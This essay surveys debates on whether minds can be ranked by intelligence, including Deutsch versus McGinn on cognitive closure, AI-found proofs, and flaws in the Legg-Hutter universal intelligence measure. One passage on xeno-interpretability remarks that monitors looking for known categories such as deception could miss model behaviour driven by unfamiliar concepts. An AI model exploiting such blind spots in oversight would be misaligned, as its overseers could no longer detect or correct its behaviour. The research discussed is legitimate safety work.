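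Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, support the trade-off with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem. For example, suppose a machine prints three binary digits, and a player who has seen the first two must guess the third. After seeing 00, any guess is right for one of the two possible strings, 000 and 001, and wrong for the other. The same is true of every other opening pair, so if all eight strings count equally, every player averages half right, no better than tossing a coin. But this result depends on giving worlds with no pattern as much weight as orderly ones. In a world where patterns tend to continue, a player who guesses 0 after 00 does better than the coin. The theorem rules out a method that is best in every possible world,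 but it is little help in judging whether one mind can beat another in the world they both live in.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same resources, because a system that divides a fixed supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could predict the shapes of proteins as well as AlphaFold, a system built for that task, unless it developed specialised parts inside. This argument overstates how much a generalist loses, because one skill, such as reading, can serve many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. But when tasks compete for the same capacity, learning one can make the system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer.

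These trade-offs apply when a machine's resources are fixed. Any modern phone is better at arithmetic than a pocket calculator from the 1970s, even though it also takes photographs and plays music. A specialised machine may always beat a general one of the same size, but a large enough general machine could still beat a human at both predicting protein structures and doing laundry.

Whether machines will overtake humans in every ability is an open empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some strengths for as long as AI systems have a different architecture, but Google DeepMind expects otherwise. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company's new institute defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In its September 2026 launch essay, the institute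 acknowledged that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but expected those gaps to close soon. A different architecture is a good reason to expect uneven progress but a weaker reason to expect permanent gaps, especially in abilities that companies can make money by improving.

### Are humans general?

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the term for human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are terrible at because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind,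 replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Researchers usually use "universal intelligence" to mean Legg and Hutter's idea of acting well across all computable environments. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described the brain as an approximation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, has limited time and memory, but Hassabis found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the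 Boeing 747.

LeCun and his co-authors (Goldfeder and colleagues) answer with an argument about efficiency. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, no brain has unlimited memory, time or attention. Under real limits, they say, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly had argued similarly eight years earlier that all computers are equivalent if one ignores time, but that in the real world a slow answer can be fatal.

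Humans can master only a tiny sliver of the possible rules for answering yes or no. With two yes-or-no inputs there are four possible situations, and so sixteen possible rules. With *n* inputs there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections, which is Yudkowsky's figure, and each stores ten binary digits, then it has 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible states. Fifty inputs are enough to give more rules than that. A machine with a million times as much memory would have fewer states than there are rules for seventy inputs. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to follow one is to look up each answer in an enormous table. If failing to master them makes humans specialists, every possible finite mind is a specialist too, and the word doesn't distinguish humans from other finite minds.

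Hassabis's claim has a matching weakness. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks that made it as intelligent as a person. Learning also requires finding a program, which is different from being able to run it. The physicist David Deutsch nevertheless draws a strong conclusion about human understanding from this kind of universality. Hassabis's example of the 747 is stronger. Natural selection can't have favoured people for their skill at designing aircraft, so human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them.

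Much of this dispute is about the word "general", since both sides agree that brains are finite and that people can learn a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues make a more important claim, that humans only feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun made the same point in a talk at Columbia University, saying that people can only imagine the problems they are able to imagine. This is a truism, but also a fair warning, because any list of problems that humans draw up leaves out the ones they never thought of. People can still discover some of their blind spots from outside, as they did by learning that bats find their way by echolocation, which hardly any humans can do.

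Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, only good for a human, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. This claim assumes a scale of chess ability on which all humans rank low, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's diagram than to Kelly's symphonies. Specialised minds can still fit on a single scale, since a specialist may rank lower than a mind with more abilities.

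In place of general intelligence, they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal of AI research. A system with this kind of intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, and they deliberately leave open what counts as useful. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. The definition requires one system to be capable of learning both, but this is compatible with the slogan if separate copies of the system learn separate tasks.

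The proposal still leads to a ranking. Given time to adapt, a system that met the definition would beat humans at every human task, and so would rank above them in just the way the Princeton essay describes. Comparing learning speeds also brings back the problem of how to weight different skills. If one system learns languages faster and another learns to juggle faster, someone has to decide how much each skill counts before saying which learns faster overall.

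### Maps of minds

Another response is to map minds instead of ranking them. Solé and colleagues drew a map of life without brains and a second map of animals with nervous systems and artificial agents. The second map's axes are computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between agents, and agency. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interaction. Honeybee colonies have more agency, because individual bees also learn and remember. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, and a large empty region separates them from living things.

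Solé and colleagues use "agency" to mean a system's capacity to keep itself in existence. Their formula measures how much changing the way the system chooses actions would alter its expected distance from breakdown. An animal that stops acting soon dies, whereas engineers can pause, copy or restart a program without harming it. This difference between organisms and current machines is real, but it isn't one of intelligence. The measure also depends heavily on circumstances. A sailor has more agency by this formula in a storm than in harbour, because his choices there have more effect on his survival.

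A third map covers pairings of humans and AI systems. In the text, its axes are the complexity of the AI, the depth of the exchange and how much control the human keeps, but in the caption the complexity of the human replaces control. This small slip shows how much freedom there is in choosing a map's axes. One region contains close pairings in which the human has lost control, such as a lonely user whose chatbot keeps encouraging a delusion. The region with complex AI and deep exchanges was largely empty until language models arrived. A region may therefore be empty only because nobody has built the right system yet, and it can fill within a few years.

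In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao compare the change in how people see minds to the end of the Earth-centred cosmos. They write that people until recently put human intelligence at the centre of the cognitive universe, and are now finding or making other "planets" of intelligence, comparable to the human one in many ways and quite different in others. Klowden and Tao suggest accepting that human and artificial minds belong to the same category, without arguing over which deserves to be the centre. People can still care most about human concerns, just as they care most about the Earth while knowing it is one planet among many.

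They offer this as an alternative to two views of a future in which AI matches experts at every practical task. The first is that human thought has a special, indefinable status, a claim that has to be narrowed each time a machine does something new. The second is that human thinking will soon be pointless. Chess supports their middle position, since people still play it and study it with programs that no grandmaster can beat.

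The comparison with astronomy counts against treating human abilities as the standard for all minds, but it doesn't count against a single scale of intelligence. Astronomers who gave up the idea of a centre could still rank the planets by mass, with Jupiter at about three hundred times the mass of the Earth.

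## Whether other minds could understand what humans cannot

A mind that ranked above humans might only do human thinking faster and with a better memory, or it might understand things that no human could, however patiently someone explained them. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, some extraterrestrials might comprehend things equally far beyond people. David Deutsch rejects the idea that such things exist. The philosopher Colin McGinn accepts it and thinks one example is how the brain produces consciousness.

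### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*. Like Hassabis, he starts from universal computation. A brain can run any program that any computer can run, so its hardware limits it only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both. If somebody builds a faster-thinking machine, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

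Deutsch argues that even if some kinds of understanding needed a specialised piece of brain that humans lack, engineers could in principle give a person the missing ability. The piece would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, as every other part does, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch adds that if part of the world made sense only to superhuman minds, the world would not be explicable, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural. But the tides have a natural explanation even though no dog can understand it. Deutsch has to assume that no natural explanation is beyond humans in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

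His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. When another mind understands something, a physical process is going on in it, and some program could reproduce that process.
3. A human with enough extra time and memory could therefore run that program.
4. Anyone who runs the program understands what the other mind understands.
5. So humans can understand anything that any mind can.

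The theory of computation supports the first step, and most physicists would accept the second, but neither the theory nor physics supplies the fourth. The theory describes which outputs a machine can produce from which inputs, and it does not include a concept of understanding. A clerk with pencil and paper could work through every instruction of Deep Rybka 3, a chess program far stronger than Kasparov, and arrive at excellent moves without knowing why any of them was good. Working without sleep at one operation a second, he would need almost ninety years to reproduce one second of the program's work.

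Drawing on Deutsch's remarks about brain parts, one could reply that the clerk might understand the moves if the program were part of his brain instead of a list of instructions on his desk. But this shows only what a person could understand after such an operation. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If this means that apes can understand quantum mechanics, then almost any large brain can understand almost anything. But if the changes would turn the ape into a different kind of mind, then a human with an alien program installed might be a different kind of mind too.

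Deutsch thinks the difference is that humans already have the program that matters, because they can create explanations. Patel asked about a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, apparently to test a theory about how doors open. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program that works in new surroundings without any creativity. People telling a scary story around a campfire need much less sophisticated programming, but they are being creative. His argument works only if creativity is all or nothing, because if it comes in degrees, humans may also have only a limited amount. Cats don't tell stories, which fits his view but would also fit a large difference of degree.

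Patel also asked about differences among people. By his figures, 21 to 24% of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. If they couldn't learn quantum computing, not every human is a universal explainer. Deutsch answered that a difficulty shared by so many people can't be a hardware defect. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to study, and to his own relatives, who learned new languages quickly once they had to emigrate. But languages are a favourable example, since nearly every child learns one. Nobody has shown that nearly every adult could learn quantum computing if they had to.

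Deutsch accepts that time sets real limits. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ different trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe. But in 1962 mathematicians published a method that builds the best trip out of the best partial trips. It takes roughly a trillion steps for thirty cities, or about a quarter of an hour on the same computer.

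A hopeless problem can become easy when someone finds the right method. A mind that kept finding such methods where humans couldn't would, in practice, exceed them in more than speed, because no realistic amount of extra hardware would make up the difference.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argues that every kind of mind has limits that come from how it forms concepts. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

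McGinn argues from an analogy with animals. Minds are products of biology, just as bodies are, and each kind has its own strengths and limits. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and humans grasp things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. He sees no reason to expect that humans can grasp everything. He also thinks a property is no less real because some minds can't grasp it, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible ones.

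McGinn also imagines a mind whose every concept is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that something needed explaining, and it would then stay puzzled forever. John Locke thought that humans were in this position about matter. McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about the next problem said to be beyond human understanding.

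McGinn's candidate is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people can look for that property only by introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he doesn't think observing the brain can reveal the link either. He adds that a complete theory would have to explain what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echo, and nobody could understand that part without a concept of the bat's experience, which he thinks humans can't form. He calls the long failure to solve the problem suggestive but "scarcely conclusive".

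McGinn cites Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky as allies, and *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out their reasoning. Fodor argued that anything able to think must have some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. He could not see how a mind could have such a structure without limits on what it can believe. Chomsky compared science with language. He thinks children have inborn assumptions about grammar that let them learn human languages easily but would make some other possible languages unlearnable. If science also depends on an inborn faculty, some true theories are probably out of its reach. Chomsky calls the questions that humans can answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries", but doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between them.

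Vlerick accepts that the mind has built-in limits but denies that they must put any part of the world beyond its understanding. One creature might locate points on a map by coordinates, and another by dividing the map into smaller and smaller squares. Each would have thoughts that the other can't have, yet both could locate every point. A limit on how a mind represents things need not limit which things it can represent. This is a good answer to the claim that some things must be beyond human understanding, though Vlerick allows that some may be anyway. The form of a representation can also matter a great deal in practice. Roman numerals stand for the same whole numbers as modern ones, but they make long division much harder.

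Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the comparison with animals fails because humans have language. A monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, but people understand questions about consciousness. Kriegel holds that understanding a question includes understanding its possible answers. Dennett adds that if people can understand every English sentence, they should be able to understand whichever book of English sentences best explains consciousness.

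Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends McGinn by distinguishing closure caused by a lack of language from closure with other causes. If an animal fails to grasp something for reasons unrelated to language, the fact that humans have language doesn't undermine the analogy. Many philosophers also think that people understand the question of what it is like to be a bat but could never know the answer. Demircioglu claims only that the analogy makes human closure plausible, which seems right. Dennett's point about books is weaker than it looks, because a reader can understand every sentence of a long argument without understanding the argument.

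### Having an answer without grasping it

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes between two senses of "understand", which are having an accurate theory of something and finding the theory intelligible. People can do either without the other. Medieval astronomers found Ptolemy's system intelligible, although it wrongly puts the Earth at the centre. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, but many of them say they can't picture a particle in two places at once.

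In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can visualise a tesseract the way they can visualise a cube, but its properties are easy to work out. Sliding a square out of its plane makes a cube. This doubles the square's four corners to eight and gives twelve edges, four from each of the two squares and four traced by the moving corners. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction doubles the corners again, to sixteen, and gives 32 edges, 12 from each of the two cubes and 8 traced by the moving corners.

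Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only intelligibility. In a later book, McGinn describes how the head spins when people try to see how a brain could produce experience. That might show that the true theory would feel baffling, but not that science can't find it. McGinn could answer that he was asking for a theory that makes the link intelligible, and that a table matching brain states to experiences wouldn't be one, however accurate. This is a fair answer, but it makes his claim more modest, because science could then discover everything about consciousness that an experiment can test and still leave people puzzled.

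Another objection is that McGinn considers only the unaided brain. He remarked that humans can't fly, and Vlerick replies that they fly in aeroplanes. Boudry and colleagues make the same point about thinking, which people extend with writing, mathematics, computers and one another's help. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and concluded that a species used to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since then. People can keep combining thinking tools and inventing new ones, so Boudry and colleagues know of no fixed limit to what humans might represent. They expect science to get slower and more expensive, but not to reach a point where it must stop.

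Boudry and colleagues also want McGinn to show that no possible combination of tools would help humans understand consciousness. Nobody could show that, and it is equally hard to show that some combination would. The history of science favours optimism, but it leaves out whatever lies in humans' blind spots. If tools and colleagues count as part of the mind, the claim that humans can understand everything no longer means that any one person can. Boudry and colleagues say, for example, that the scientific community understands the discovery of the Higgs boson even though probably no single scientist understands all of it.

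### Two proofs from November 2026

Two proofs found by AI give some idea of how far people can follow a result they didn't find themselves. One settles the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that turn a string of zeros and ones into a number between 0 and 1. If the number varies a good deal from one random string to another, at least one position in the string must have a noticeable effect by itself. The new proof guarantees an effect of at least about 1/*d*⁶, where *d* is the formula's degree, the largest number of positions it multiplies together at once.

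The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one by reading the most influential position in the data, then the next, until the rest hardly matter. Quantum computers therefore can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model, as its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes.

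Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He trusted it because a computer had checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs whose every step a machine can verify, and because human experts had worked through it and understood it. He added, "*I'm* no longer an expert on my own conjecture!" Four of those experts had already published a guide, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organises the argument into four main steps and connects each to existing mathematics. They accept a weaker numerical result to bring out the main ideas, and they used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof.

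Researchers had spent years on this conjecture, some building their whole research programmes around it, so the proof was evidently much harder to find than to understand. This mildly supports Deutsch's view, because it suggests that a machine can be far better than people at discovery without discovering anything they can't follow.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is much harder to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann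 Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran his own checks, including one with a second, independently written verifier, and found no errors.

Mathematicians do understand the outline. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, the proof consists of one hard estimate and then two steps that experts understand well. The estimate shows that a certain weighted count of primes up to *x* never rises much above the square root of *x* on certain long stretches of numbers. If the hypothesis were false, the count would have to rise higher somewhere on those stretches. A symmetry then completes the proof.

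The hard estimate is the part of the proof that people do not yet understand. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, and the version of 22 November reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them. The Lean code contains a complete proof, but there is no version that people can read. Torres (2026) collected early reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

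This could be the first sign of a limit, but a more ordinary explanation is the proof's length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's admission that he made no effort to keep the code short and that most of it is probably unnecessary. On 25 November the GitHub user lsernau, in *grh-lean*, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need sixteen years to read the original and less than a month to read the shorter one. Reading a proof isn't the same as understanding it, but the change shows how much of the difficulty came from length alone. A few weeks of partial understanding are also very weak evidence that humans will never fully understand the proof.

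Neither proof directly tests McGinn's claim, because mathematicians already have the concepts the proofs start from, though the proofs may be too long for a person to follow. Everything in a Lean proof rests on definitions and three standard axioms that people chose, and the Riemann proof relies on ideas that number theorists already use, such as Galois representations. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, mathematicians now have an accurate account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working on grasping it.

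Even if people could understand any single result, they may not have time to understand all of them. Torres mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt each. One team of experts spending two weeks on each would need about fourteen and a half years. Aaronson wondered when, "if ever", people would have time to digest everything that AI is now proving. So Deutsch could be right about what humans can understand in principle, even if the share of knowledge that any human does understand keeps shrinking.

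### Looking for concepts that humans lack

A better test of McGinn's claim would be a concept that another mind uses and no human can form. *Xeno-Interpretability*, a September 2026 paper by Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, proposes looking for such concepts inside language models. By this the paper means distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. It excludes ideas that people merely hadn't thought of, since people can understand those once someone states them.

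Researchers usually search models for things they can already name. To find where a model represents truth or refusal, for example, they compare its internal activity on examples they have labelled. This method is unlikely to find a distinction that nobody has labelled. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might detect a pattern of activity, measure when it occurs, and change the model's behaviour by strengthening or removing it, without being able to say what it means. Pierucci and colleagues think this matters for safety because people who monitor AI systems look for categories they know, such as deception, and may miss behaviour that depends on something else.

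They also argue mathematically that there is room for such concepts. All finite descriptions can be listed from shortest to longest. Suppose a system has infinitely many possible states, and call any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that don't a property. No list can contain all of these properties. Given any list, one can define a new property that differs from the first property on the first state, from the second on the second state, and so on. The new property differs from everything on the list, so some properties have no finite description.

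The proof is sound, but it applies to an idealised system. A real language model has a finite number of states, and anyone with its program can describe exactly when a given pattern occurs, if only by giving the calculation that produces it. Such a description may run to billions of numbers and help nobody understand the pattern. The search is for a distinction with no *useful* human description, and counting can't show whether any exist. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is a question for experiment.

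The experiments will be hard to interpret. If researchers find a pattern that strongly affects a model's behaviour and can't explain it, the pattern may be beyond human understanding, or it may be a mixture of familiar concepts that nobody has separated yet. People might also learn the new concept through practice, much as physicists develop a feel for quantum mechanics over years of work. A good explanation of a pattern would show that it isn't an example of closure, but repeated failures to explain it wouldn't prove that humans could never understand it.

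## Whether one number for intelligence can be defined

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to decide how much weight to give each task. Legg and Hutter had proposed one nineteen years earlier. Their measure, universal intelligence, gives every possible agent a single number and takes its weights from the theory of computation rather than from what people value. It is precise enough to prove theorems about, and the most important of these theorems weakens the case for the measure.

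### Building the measure

An agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal to a dog or a simple program, but can reward it for doing well. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two is right 81% of the time, and an intelligent player would notice this and switch.

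The agent's results in each environment must then be combined into one number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter didn't want to impose one weighting of early and late rewards on every environment, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 and let each environment's rewards reflect its own weighting. The agent's success in an environment, *V*, is its total reward there, averaged over chance events.

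The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with random events, provided a program can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

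Betting on the simplest explanation can be intelligent even when it turns out to be wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want their measure to favour agents who reason well on average.

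To make "simpler" exact, they use the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, counted in binary digits. This length is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the record of the tosses. Each extra digit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power −*K*. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over all the environments μ, of weight times success:

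Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. A program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher than one that acts at random. A program that also remembers its own last move scores higher again, because it can succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. No real machine could run AIXI, because at each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, weights them all by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

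Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score on their measure, so even someone who accepts it can't yet use it to say how high humans rank. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

Nobody can calculate a score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those run for a very long time and which never stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that this makes the measure unsuitable for testing real agents directly. One can still estimate it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments, or replace *K* with a version that also counts running time. An older test,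 the C-test, uses such a version for letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", and people who took it got reasonable results. A definition can still be good if its value can't be calculated exactly. Randomness, for example, is a useful concept even though nobody can prove by testing that a sequence is random.

### How a ranking can reverse

A bigger problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for chess could be one word long. Mathematicians call the chosen language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines give them different lengths:

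| Environment | Agent A's success | Agent B's success | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4875, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2 the coin game and the card game swap weights. A's score falls to 0.2625 and B's rises to 0.7125, although neither agent has changed. A leads whenever the coin game has more than about 54% of the total weight. The coin game has 57% on machine 1 but only 14% on machine 2.

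The choice of machine has a limited effect on program length. Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every program, can imitate any other if it first loads a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. This is often negligible, since a hundred extra digits hardly matter in a program of a million. But here each extra digit halves a weight, so a translator of 100 digits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the example, two digits were enough to change the winner.

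Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as people used simple reference machines. Eight years later, Hutter helped prove that the effect can be large.

### A machine on which doing nothing wins

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable agent there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The agent can even be one that never does anything. The proof works by making every other way of behaving disastrous:

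1. Choose a policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Take an ordinary weighting of all environments and treat it as a lottery that decides which environment the agent will face.
3. Build a trap. It behaves exactly like the lottery as long as the agent does what the chosen policy would do. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero and stays there forever.
4. Give the trap about 99% of the weight and the ordinary lottery about 1%. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate weighting, and some universal machine produces it.

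Suppose that doing nothing earns 0.05 in the ordinary lottery, because a few environments give reward whatever the agent does. It also earns 0.05 in the trap, so its overall score is 0.05. An agent that acts in the first round gets nothing from the trap and at most 1 from the lottery, which has only 1% of the weight. Its score therefore can't be more than about 0.01, so even a very clever agent that acts scores lower than one that does nothing. The same is true in later rounds as long as doing nothing is expected to earn more than 0.01 from then on. Giving the trap more weight delays the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. With enough weight, so little reward is left by then that acting hardly affects the score.

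The highest possible score on this machine is low, because the trap ruins any agent that does anything useful. So the agent that does nothing is near the top only because the others do so badly. But Leike and Hutter also describe an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and another brings none. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001. They use the same method to show that AIXI, the best possible agent on one machine, can score close to zero on another.

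These machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The theorem shows that the definition's only requirement for a reference machine, that it be universal, puts almost no limit on the ranking. It doesn't show that reasonable machines would give very different rankings of real agents. Keeping only the comparisons that come out the same on every machine doesn't help, because Leike and Hutter prove that there are none once every computable environment counts. Anyone who wants one number therefore needs a further reason to prefer some machines to others.

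### Equal weights and simple worlds

A measure of intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others. If all problems have the same weight, every method does equally well on average, according to the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Some critics took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their weights aren't equal. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls equal weights absurd as a description of the real world.

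This reply is correct, but together with the trap it restricts how the measure can set its weights, because every method ties if the weights are equal and almost any agent can win if they are chosen freely. The measure therefore needs a good reason for using unequal weights, and the proposed reason is simplicity.

Simplicity is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter studied the search for a function's highest value when the only way to learn an option's value is to try it. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), they found that some search methods are better than others when simpler functions are given more weight. But the advantage becomes quite small as the number of options grows, because many simple functions are hard to search. For example, if one of a million closed boxes holds a prize, about twenty binary digits are enough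 to say which one, but someone without a clue will open about half a million boxes on average before finding it. For prediction, however, the same kind of weighting leads to methods that are provably ideal in some ways.

A complex environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter describe a very intricate one that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity on purpose, because Occam's razor concerns how simple an explanation is, not how hard it is to act on. Still, people usually think that solving harder problems is better evidence of intelligence, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists the lack of a real measure of difficulty among the recurring objections.

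Simple environments also dominate the sum. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of environments has 99% of the total, and infinitely many others share the remaining 1%. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed letters. On an ordinary machine, the rules of chess would probably need more, and a conversation or a day's work in a hospital would need far more. The measure can therefore rank two agents mainly by how they perform in environments too simple to be of practical interest.

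Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get a high score by memorising enough of AIXI's first moves and then repeating one move forever. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever method or a huge table of answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. That position is reasonable, but most people wouldn't call an agent widely successful if it only repeats one move after its table runs out.

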